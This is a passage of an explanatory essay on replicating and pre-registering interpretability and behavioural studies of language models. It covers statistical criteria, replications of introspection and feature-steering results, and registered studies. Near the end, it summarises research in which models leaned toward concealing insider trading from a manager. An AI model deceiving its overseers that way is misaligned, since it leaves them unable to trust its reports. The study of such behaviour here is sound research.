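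The 33% is a convention, and 25% or 50% are also defensible. The advantage of the small-telescopes standard is that it depends only on the original sample size, not on the original result. FORRT illustrates this with three studies of 793 people in total that found a correlation of −0.11, with an interval from −0.22 to −0.01. Showing that the true value lies outside that interval would take 108,218 participants, whereas the small-telescopes standard requires 3,569.

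### How many fresh items to use

Copying the original sample size is usually a mistake. Simonsohn's rule is to use 2.5 times as many items, which gives about 80% power to reject the benchmark if the true effect is zero. The constructed example would need 30 new concepts. FORRT considers 80% too low, because a wrong verdict could discredit a true finding, and recommends 4.5 times the original sample for 95% power, which would take 54 concepts. Both rules assume that the items are independent.

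Many researchers instead choose a sample size that would detect the effect the original study reported. Data Colada calls this noisy and wasteful because a small study's estimate is so uncertain. One version aims for 90% power to detect 75% of the observed effect. This would take 25 concepts if the original constructed correlation had been 0.80, 34 if it had been 0.70, and 48 if it had been 0.60. Differences of that size between samples of twelve are mostly luck, so the replication's sample size would also depend mostly on luck.

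### Other definitions of success and failure

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* explains in its subtitle why the criteria vary: "a multitude of questions leads to a multitude of metrics". A replicator who applies different criteria to the same data can therefore reach conflicting conclusions without making a mistake.

Held's sceptical p-value asks whether the original and the replication together would persuade a doubter. The calculation starts with a sceptic who expects effects to be close to zero, and gives this sceptic just enough prior doubt to find the original result unconvincing. The replication succeeds if its result conflicts with that prior. When both studies have the same sample size, the formula is simple:

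$$z_S^2=\frac{1}{1/z_o^2+1/z_r^2}$$

Here *z*ₒ and *z*ᵣ are the original and replication estimates divided by their standard errors. Converting *z*ₛ to a p-value in the usual way gives the sceptical p-value, which is always larger than either study's p-value.

In Held's example, the original effect is 0.57 (p = 0.0005) and the replication effect is 0.33 (p = 0.046), with equally wide intervals. Both are significant, but the sceptical p-value is 0.083, partly because the effect shrank so much. In the constructed example, the fresh correlation of zero gives a sceptical p-value of 1. Even a second correlation of exactly 0.70 would have fallen short, with a sceptical p-value of 0.066. With twelve fresh concepts, the correlation would have had to reach 0.76. With unlimited fresh concepts, it would still have to exceed 0.63, so a true correlation of 0.50 would not count as a success. The sceptical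 p-value is a sensible standard for deciding whether to trust the original study, but not for deciding whether probe accuracy is related to steering.

A researcher can use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is too small to matter. She first has to name the smallest correlation she would care about. Suppose she would stop using probes to screen concepts if the true correlation were below 0.30. An observed correlation of zero across twelve new concepts doesn't rule out 0.30 (one-sided p = 0.18), and the same result across thirty narrowly fails to. She would need about 68 concepts to have an 80% chance of ruling it out when the true correlation is zero. A full equivalence test would also rule out large negative correlations, but the one-sided test is enough here because the original claim predicts a positive correlation.

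A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence for a zero correlation, but its value depends on the alternative that zero is compared with. If the alternative is the range of values that the original result suggests, the data from the twelve fresh concepts favour zero by 7.7 to 1. If it is a spread of modest correlations around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale, they favour zero by only 1.3 to 1. The data are therefore fairly good evidence against a correlation as strong as the original, but almost no evidence against a weak one. FORRT warns that an alternative giving much weight to implausibly large effects will unfairly favour zero.

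The table applies these criteria to a constructed fresh correlation of exactly zero.

| Criterion | Question | 12 fresh concepts | 30 fresh concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Is the fresh correlation different from zero? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Difference test or prediction interval | Does the fresh result differ from the original? | Not shown (p = 0.07) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Small telescopes | Is the true correlation too small for the original study to have detected? | Not shown (p = 0.06) | Yes (p = 0.004) |
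| Sceptical p-value | Would both results together persuade a sceptic? | No | No |
| Equivalence test against 0.30 | Is the true correlation too small to matter? | Not shown (p = 0.18) | Not shown (p = 0.054) |
| Bayes factor | Does zero predict the fresh result better than the original estimate does? | Yes, 7.7 to 1 | Yes, 25 to 1 |

The small-telescopes test is the most practical choice for a replication of a small correlation, because the replicator can set the benchmark and the sample size without relying on the original estimate. An equivalence test is more relevant if someone wants to use the correlation for a particular purpose.

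### Introspection in Claude and in open models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so nobody outside the company can directly replicate an experiment on Claude's activations. Other researchers have to use open models, which makes their replications conceptual.

In one such experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude can report changes to its own activations. He made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations when it read a request to talk about the word and subtracting the average for other words. He added a vector to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection,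 it never claimed to notice one.

Choosing the best layer and strength probably makes the 20% figure somewhat too high, but it can't explain the whole result, because a model would hardly ever name a random word by chance.

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on the open model Llama-3.1-405B using two concepts, love and writing in capital letters. The model never met the strict standard in 400 trials with an injection. That standard required it to report the injected concept coherently and name it before the concept had influenced its text. The model wrote normally at low strengths but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense.

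This null result is weaker evidence about concepts in general than the 400 trials suggest, because they tested only two concepts. If a 20% success rate meant that a model could recognize one concept in five, two random concepts would both fail 64% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take fourteen random concepts that all failed. The two tested here weren't random. Both had worked on Claude, which makes their failure somewhat more informative than the calculation suggests. But the researcher also used compressed weights and different software for the injections, and either could have affected the result.

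The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains Claude after its initial training on text. But the experiment can't show what makes Claude different, because the two models also differ in design and training data, and possibly in size. It does count against the idea that every large chat model can introspect in this sense, though Lindsey's claims were narrower than that. He called the ability highly unreliable and found no sign of it in the versions of Claude that had only the initial training.

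*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes several other attempts on open models. Vogel reported success with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, given suitable prompts. Rivera and Africa got another Qwen model to detect 95.5% of injections, but only after training it to do so. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and that they tend to guess common words such as "apple". So whether the result replicates depends partly on whether a model has to name the concept or only detect the injection.

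Singh and colleagues tested Lindsey's interpretation instead. They added trials in which they tampered with the text of the prompt rather than the activations. A model that can inspect its own activations should be able to tell the two kinds of tampering apart, but three open models could not do so reliably. Those models may only be detecting that something unusual has happened. The same might be true of Claude, but only Anthropic can run that test on Claude.

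### Working memory in Claude and Qwen

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, had an advance draft of another paper when he wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The paper claims that language models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that a method called the J-lens can read it. The J-lens estimates how a tiny change in the activations would affect the words that the model goes on to produce. Nanda and two colleagues repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got varied results:

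- They successfully repeated tests involving several languages and misspelled words.
- They had moderate success when they told the model to think about something while it wrote about something else.
- They found a weak positive effect when they changed a concept in the activations and asked the model to report it.
- They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic.

A test of two-step questions was harder to judge. An example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", where the model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Swapping the intermediate country in Qwen's activations changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the result doesn't show that Qwen uses the intermediate step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy.

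He concludes that the core claims replicated, which is reasonable given how many of the experiments supported them. But he relied on judgement for some verdicts. The scores on a test of word associations looked poor, but he counted the test as a success after inspecting individual examples. His explanation is plausible, since the test accepted only one answer where several were sensible, but a less sympathetic reader could have called the same scores a failure.

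Nanda thinks the poetry and arithmetic replications may have failed because of mistakes in his setup or because his model was weaker. These failures deserve more attention because Anthropic's versions of the two experiments were part of the evidence that had persuaded him. Testing only arithmetic problems that Qwen can solve without writing out its working would help narrow down the explanation. If the J-lens still found no intermediate numbers, the failure could not be due to a lack of ability.

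### Feature steering on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested two claims Anthropic made about Claude 3 Sonnet: that sparse autoencoders produce features people can interpret, and that researchers can steer the model with those features. Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and ready-made autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer.

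They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness and for lists also behaved as labelled.

Other features did not behave as their labels suggested. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. A feature labelled as referring to climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only when the feature was strengthened further. Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in a single layer and wrote a list of matching words for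 each. Only two of the five features responded most strongly to their own list.

The successes and failures are compatible because they bear on different claims. The successes replicate the finding that some features are interpretable and useful for steering, while the failures show that a feature's label isn't a reliable guide to its effects. A few examples are enough to support either claim, but not to estimate how common good features are. That would require drawing features at random and testing each one against criteria fixed in advance, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample.

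The failures are also weaker evidence about Claude than about Llama. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as Ronge and colleagues had in each layer. A larger set might separate "coffee" from "coffin". Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume that different models learn similar features. Anthropic's researchers had also said they didn't expect every feature to have a single clean meaning.

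### What a null on another model can show

When the original model is closed, a null result on an open model has at least three possible explanations. The original result may be wrong, it may be right but specific to the original model, or the method may not have worked on the new model.

A null result is weaker evidence against a finding when the replication uses a different model. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a finding about a closed model has a 50% chance of being true, and that a direct replication would give a positive result 80% of the time if the finding is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A null result from the direct replication would lower the reader's estimate to 17%. If the replication used an open model instead, and a true finding had a 60% chance of holding there as well, a null result would lower the estimate only to 34%. If the method also had only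 a 30% chance of working on the open model, the estimate would fall only to 46%.

With the 80% detection rate, a success on the open model would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%, assuming that a finding that is false for the closed model is also false for the open one. A successful replication on another model is therefore stronger evidence for a claim than a failed one is against it.

Researchers can make a null result more informative by showing that their method works on the new model. In the introspection experiment, they could first find a strength at which the injected vector clearly influences ordinary writing without making it incoherent. If the model still didn't report the injection, a faulty vector would be a less likely explanation. Testing several open models would also help, since a finding that fails on all of them is unlikely to be general. The finding could still be true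 of Claude, but to test that, Anthropic would have to repeat the original procedure with fresh concepts or give outside researchers enough access to do it themselves.

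## Pre-registering an interpretability replication

Nanda judged some of his replications only after seeing the scores, so readers can't know whether he would have reached the same verdicts if he had expected failure. A researcher can avoid this doubt by pre-registering, which means making a dated, unalterable record of the hypothesis, items, analysis and decision rule before seeing the data.

Medical researchers adopted pre-registration before psychologists did. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists followed after a run of failed replications, which Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. In the best-known replication project, from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half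 as large. Researchers can now register a plan in a few minutes on sites such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted.

### What a registration can and cannot do

A registration lets readers tell a prediction from an explanation made afterwards. In *Reproducibility*, a paper on AI governance, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) warn that presenting such explanations as predictions makes researchers overconfident and produces more false positives. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the choice of analysis didn't depend on the data, and readers can check this if the registration names one layer and one steering measure. Boekel's team registered their choice of brain regions for the same purpose.

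A registration also exposes changes to the plan. A researcher may have good reasons for a change, for instance if the software for her steering experiment has a bug. Vaccaro accepts changes if the researcher discloses and justifies them. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and ask whether each change favoured the hypothesis.

Registration doesn't make a small sample informative. A registered test on twelve fresh concepts has as little power as an unregistered one.

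Pre-registration doesn't fix a bad measure either. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used ideas from physics to predict which parts of a language model can be compressed. One registered check compared, layer by layer, how attention fades with distance between tokens and how varied the activations are. The prediction, its date and the decision rule were all in order, and the check passed with a correlation of 0.523. Lu later noticed that, on average, 84% of the positions in the attention data were padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.047.

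A registered prediction can also come true when the theory behind it is wrong. If the constructed correlation came from distinctive vocabulary, it would still hold on new concepts, and registering it would make it more credible without revealing the cause. Registration helps here only by committing the researcher to run a control, such as repeating the test on a randomized copy of the model.

### Registered reports

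A researcher who files an ordinary pre-registration doesn't involve a journal until she has results. With a registered report, a journal sends the hypotheses and methods to peer reviewers before anyone collects data, and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. *Cortex* became the first journal to accept registered reports in 2013, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a newsletter on null results and replications in neuroscience.

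The difference matters because of the significance filter. A researcher who pre-registers a study and gets a null result can still leave it unpublished, or find that no journal wants it. With a registered report, the journal has already agreed to publish the result. Reviewers can also ask for more concepts or a better control while there is still time to add them.

Waiting for reviewers delays the start of the experiment. This is a problem in machine learning, where conferences have fixed deadlines and a model can look dated within months. A researcher who can't wait can still pre-register on her own and send the plan to the original author for comments.

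Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which pre-registered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if registration reduces selective reporting, but it could also happen because researchers register different kinds of hypotheses, or because those who register are more careful to begin with.

### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already had a safeguard, the held-out test set. A benchmark's creators fix the questions and the scoring, so developers can't choose them to suit a model. But a test set doesn't help much when the researcher invents the measurement. For example, someone who studies twelve concepts with her own texts, probe and steering measure has no standard test set to hold out.

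NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, where researchers submitted proposals without results, as in a registered report. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe these and similar efforts as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences.

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman and colleagues (2023) proposed a short template for pre-registering work on models that predict outcomes from data. They were concerned about decisions that depend on the data and about unintentional reuse of test data. They explored the template's use in a qualitative study with machine-learning researchers.

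Vaccaro's proposal, published at ICML, covers experiments that treat language models as participants, for instance in economic games or moral dilemmas. Researchers using her template state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings for generating answers and the rules for handling refusals. They also describe what they tried beforehand, including how many prompts and which models. For experiments in stages, they can register conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Most of this applies to interpretability, but an interpretability registration must also specify layers, token positions, probes and interventions.

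There is no evidence that any interpretability venue requires pre-registration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote in 2025 that AI research venues did not require it, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still asking conferences and journals to encourage or require it. Neither examined interpretability workshops individually, and submission rules change every year, so there may be exceptions.

### Objections

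Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Studies with human participants are too expensive for researchers to run dozens of versions, so a plan records a decision that would be expensive to change. Anyone can rerun an experiment that uses a language model.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try many versions without leaving a record. She demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. She combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The models' estimates moved away from the number in some versions, while in others the pull was stronger than is typical in people.

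Part of that range is presumably noise, and part reflects real differences between models, so it doesn't show that every version is equally sound. But it is wide enough for a researcher to find a preferred answer. In interpretability, once the texts exist, testing another layer takes seconds, whereas testing a new concept means writing and checking new texts. It is therefore much easier to search the old items than to run the independent test that would catch a false result.

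A more troubling objection is that a researcher can run all the experiments first, keep what worked and then register it as a prediction. Vaccaro's template requires the researcher to describe her pilot work and confirm that she hasn't begun collecting data. She could lie, but the false statement would be on record, and her raw outputs or code might reveal it.

Several of the AI studies that pre-registered their predictions recorded them in Git, a system that tracks changes to files. Git is convenient, but the person who saves a change can set its date and later rewrite the history. A copy on a registry that the researcher doesn't control is stronger evidence of when the predictions were made. Lu's two earliest registration files carry the same date as the pilots they describe, and both pilots finished within about fifteen minutes. Nothing suggests that Lu ran the pilots before registering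 them, but a date alone can't rule that out when the experiments are this short.

A better protection is to make the items unknowable at registration. The researcher can name a public list of concepts and commit to sampling from it using a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a future lottery draw. Even if she tested the entire list in advance, she couldn't pick the sample.

Registration does not have to favour significance tests over estimation and prediction, though some critics say it does. A researcher can register that a correlation will lie between 0.3 and 0.6, that one method will predict better than another, or only that she will report an estimate with its interval. She does need to say what result would count against her claim, which people who prefer estimation sometimes leave out.

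The remaining worry is that pre-registration could hinder discovery, since many interesting findings come from noticing something unexpected. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the result as exploratory. This is right in principle, but it works only if reviewers accept exploratory papers. Reviewers who reward only confirmed predictions give researchers a reason to present exploratory findings as predictions.

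Another objection to registration is that any single version of an experiment is arbitrary. In Noël's study, changing the wording of a prompt reversed a correlation. Researchers can address this by registering a set of wordings and a rule for combining the results. Publishing the code is not a substitute for registration, although some argue that it is. Published code lets someone repeat the final analysis, but it doesn't show which layers and prompts the researcher tried and abandoned.

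Registration also takes effort. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists said it made projects longer and more stressful, though on the whole they recommended it.

### Whether researchers follow their plans

Peter Clayson and his team checked how closely researchers who record EEG (electrical brain activity) follow their pre-registered plans. As The Transmitter reports, they found 385 pre-registrations and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. They compared each paper with its plan on eight points, including the research question, sample size, exclusions and statistical method. Only 15 of the 92 papers (16%) followed the plan completely. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

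Full agreement on eight points is a strict standard. If a team had an independent 80% chance of matching each point, it would match all eight only 17% of the time. But the average of 60% is still low, so readers can't treat the word "pre-registered" as proof that a paper followed its plan.

Clayson suspects that the mismatches arise because busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they consider harmless, and he doesn't think they are signs of fraud. The researchers may often be right, but he points out that nobody knows how many of these changes affect the results. His own study was a registered report, and the published paper lists its departures from the plan.

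A false claim of pre-registration had more serious consequences for Protzko and colleagues, who published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in 2023. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate one another's findings. They used large samples, pre-registration and openly shared methods. They reported that 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and presented this as evidence that these practices make findings more replicable.

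*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the paper misstated which hypotheses the project was designed to test and wrongly said that the measures and analyses behind its main conclusion were pre-registered. The editors added that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported the data and analyses incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the statement about pre-registration was wrong, but they disputed the other concerns.

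The laboratories had registered the individual experiments but not the analysis across them that supported the claim in the paper's title. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by registering how they will train each probe but not how they will correlate the probes' accuracies with steering effects. A reader should therefore check that the registration covers the analysis behind the number in the abstract.

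Researchers can't yet rely on software to enforce any of this. Lu's project included a program meant to block publication of any paper whose registration was missing or too late. When Lu checked in September 2026, the program wasn't connected, and there was no evidence that it ever had been.

### A model registration

The table is a registration for a direct replication of the constructed example. All of its details are constructed.

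| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Concepts that the probe reads more accurately are easier to steer. |
| History | List every layer, probe, steering measure and exclusion that anyone tried on the original twelve concepts, and all pilot work since. |
| Model | Use the original 30-layer model, identified by a hash of its weight file, at full precision. List all software versions. |
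| Layer and position | Use layer 17 and the last token of each text. |
| Fresh concepts | Number the 600 entries in a named public inventory. Shuffle them with the first national lottery result after the registration date. Take them in order, skipping the original twelve and any concept that a named thesaurus lists as a synonym of one already chosen. |
| Texts | Generate 300 per concept with a named language model and a fixed prompt, half with the concept and half without. Split them at random into three balanced sets of 100. |
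| Probe | Train a logistic regression with the original settings on one set. Record its accuracy on another. |
| Steering | Subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, using the third set. Scale the vector to half the average length of an activation at layer 17. Try no other strength. |
| Steering effect | Continue 100 neutral prompts with and without the vector. Record the change in the share that a fixed classifier marks as expressing the concept. |
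| Exclusions | Skip a concept only if two people, who see neither score, disagree on more than 10% of its labels. Replace it with the next on the list. Keep concepts with 100% probe accuracy. |
| Sample size | 54 fresh concepts. Do not look at the correlation before the last one. |
| Primary statistic | Pearson's *r* between probe accuracy and steering effect over the 54 fresh concepts alone. Report Spearman's ρ and the pooled correlation, but do not use them for the verdict. |
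| Random baseline | Repeat the probe measurements on 20 copies of the model with random weights, and correlate each set with the real steering effects. |
| Success | *r* is 0.27 or higher. |
| Failure | *r* is below 0.27, and both measures have a reliability of at least 0.70. |
| No verdict | *r* is below 0.27 and either reliability is below 0.70; the list runs out before 54 concepts; or the code doesn't reproduce the original correlation of 0.70 from the original data. |
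| Changes | Date and explain every departure. Report the registered analysis as well wherever it is still possible. |

The hash is a short code computed from the weight file, and it changes if the file does. It identifies the weights more precisely than the model's name, which can stay the same when a company updates them.

The replication uses 54 concepts, 4.5 times the original twelve, as FORRT recommends. At that size, two thresholds happen to coincide at about 0.27: a correlation above it is significantly greater than zero, and one below it is significantly smaller than 0.47, the benchmark for what the original sample had a reasonable chance of detecting. With thirty concepts, the thresholds would be separate, and a correlation between them would be inconclusive.

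This rule gives a verdict of "success" about 2% of the time if the true correlation is zero, 59% of the time if it is 0.30, and about 95% of the time if it is 0.47. A verdict of "failure" therefore doesn't mean that the correlation is zero, and the paper should report the confidence interval alongside the verdict.

The baseline limits what the researchers may say about the cause of the correlation. It doesn't affect the verdict, because the original claim was only that the two scores are correlated. If the trained model's correlation exceeds those of all 20 random copies (p = 0.048), the researchers can attribute it at least partly to what the model learned. Otherwise they may still report that the correlation replicated, but should look for an explanation in the texts or the concepts.

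The condition on reliability keeps the researchers from mistaking a noisy measurement for a failed replication. It applies only to low correlations because independent noise in the two measures can create a correlation only by chance. To keep the noise independent, the researchers use separate texts for the probe and the steering vector. If the original study used the same texts for both, they should note the change in the registration and add the original procedure as a secondary analysis.

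The researchers should also test their scoring code on trial data before they register it, because registering faulty code would lock in its errors. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, one language model judged the output of another, and an early version of the scoring code failed to parse some of the judge's clearest positive replies and counted them as negative. In the affected data, this raised the apparent effect to 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.0 when the experiment was rerun with the repaired code.

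### Registered tests of model internals

Three mechanistic projects, meaning ones that examined activations or weights, show how registered predictions have fared.

In May 2026, an independent researcher tested the theory that a probe can read a fact from a model's activations only if predicting the next token requires that fact. The researcher trained small models on mazes and on records of visits to a website, and saved predictions in a public repository before training each model. Predicting the next step through a maze requires the current position and the goal, but not the starting point. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting point would beat the same probe on an untrained model by no more than 0.10, but the actual margin was 0.15.

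The researcher then revised the theory to say that models may also carry early parts of the input forward whether or not they need them. This explained the maze result, but it still implied that a model wouldn't keep a running total it didn't need. The researcher registered both predictions for the website records. As predicted, the size of the first request was readable, with an advantage of 0.17 over an untrained model. But a running count of large responses was also readable, with an advantage of 0.29, which contradicted the second prediction. A check added after the result reduced this advantage to 0.22, still well above the registered limit of 0.10.

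So two predictions failed and one succeeded. The researcher says the idea of carrying inputs forward passed two tests, but the maze result can't count as one because it prompted the idea. The project also weakens the claim that registration stifles discovery, because a failed prediction suggested a new hypothesis, which had its own registered test four days later.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner reports that the method registered in advance as the favourite lost. The work, from the interpretability company Goodfire, concerns parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces and then groups the pieces that belong to the same mechanism. Mayner compared ten ways of grouping the pieces on 20 small networks whose correct groupings were known. The favourite, Fisher cosine, compares how pieces influence the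 output. Its main rival, coactivation, groups pieces that matter for the same inputs.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher cosine −0.012. On another set of 27 artificial cases, Fisher cosine, the favoured method, scored 0.36 while coactivation was at chance. Mayner had registered that a comparison would count only if coactivation worked well enough to be a fair baseline, and here it did not. Mayner therefore treated the 27 cases as a diagnostic, not as partial support, and reported that the main hypothesis was refuted.

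In the same project, Mayner reported no verdict on a registered question about a language model with 67 million parameters. The plan required training and test texts from different documents, but the dataset didn't record which document each text came from. A second, amended protocol separated the data by exact text sequence, and Mayner committed to it before computing any test results. Coactivation beat the two rivals named in that protocol. This result answers the amended question but is weaker evidence about the original one, since passages from the same document could have appeared in both the training and test sets.

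Lu's project produced the longest list of failures. Of 18 completed studies, 17 were negative, although Lu had expected most of the main predictions to succeed. Lu predicted, for example, that the space needed to store each token in compressed form would correlate with the token's rarity at *r* ≥ 0.65. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.016. In a larger model, every token needed the maximum space that the method allowed, so this measure didn't vary and the correlation was undefined. Researchers should also specify in the registration how they will treat an undefined correlation.

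### Registered tests of model behaviour

Behavioural studies measure only what models write or the probabilities of their answers. They don't support claims about internal mechanisms, but researchers register and test predictions in the same way.

*Explicit, Not Longer* tested whether a language model shortening its notes is more likely to preserve a claim's uncertainty when the note states it in a labelled field instead of in brackets. Under the registered rule, the effect would be called "not shown" if a sign test across 60 new claims gave a p-value of 0.05 or more. The size prediction would fail if the labelled field's average advantage fell outside 8 to 25 percentage points. The average advantage was 15.6 points, and the labelled field did better on 38 claims and brackets on one.

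This is strong evidence for that model and that style of claim. It is weaker evidence about claims that other people would write, because the same person wrote the old and new claims to the same specification. The study also shows how small sets can mislead. The first ten claims hid the effect and suggested that it appeared in some Claude models and not in others. Sonnet 4.5, one of the supposed exceptions, had an advantage of 3.7 points with ten claims and 15.3 with sixty.

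In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer under pressure. They analysed part of their data freely, wrote down 13 claims with numerical limits, and then tested them once on the remaining data. Nine claims held, one held partly and three did not. The nine included the main claim, that asking a model about itself predicts its behaviour no better than asking about AI agents in general.

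Two of the three failures look like regression to the mean. In the first part of the data, models had seemed to describe their own behaviour better than that of other models. This advantage appeared mainly in two evaluations, where it fell from 0.21 and 0.17 to −0.11 and 0.03 in the second part. A method that had seemed to improve predictions by 0.22 made no difference in the second part. In the third failure, Blandfort and Pawar had predicted that the largest models would be no more than 0.05 better at describing themselves. The estimate was 0.02, but its interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, was too wide to confirm the prediction.

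All 13 claims concern the same models, so nine out of 13 isn't a replication rate for independent findings. Some of the limits were also generous. One claim was that a correlation would be at most 0.17, after it had been about 0.07 in the first part of the data.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether two open models favour a false answer because it would mislead someone. In one scenario, an AI trader uses inside information and a manager later asks about it. Both models leaned more towards concealment when the manager didn't already know, by 33 percentage points in one and 13 in the other. These figures are averages across wordings of the question, and Shkolnikov notes that wording had a large effect. When the question was phrased negatively, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

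The plan included checks that the models had understood each condition. The models did not meet the required standard in the conditions that varied whether concealment was beneficial. Shkolnikov still reported comparisons that used those conditions, but labelled them exploratory, and published the material departures from the plan in the appendices. Readers can use those results as ideas for another experiment without mistaking them for pass-or-fail tests of the models.

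These public cases are too few and too self-selected to show how often registered predictions in AI research succeed. Researchers who register voluntarily may be unusually careful, and those who abandon a registered project may never write it up. Still, predictions that came mainly from a theory, such as Lu's and the independent researcher's, mostly failed, while those that came from earlier measurements of the same quantity, as in the memory study and most of Blandfort and Pawar's claims, mostly held. A direct replication of a correlation also takes its prediction from an earlier measurement, but the prediction is only as good as that measurement, and a measurement from twelve concepts is a weak basis for it.
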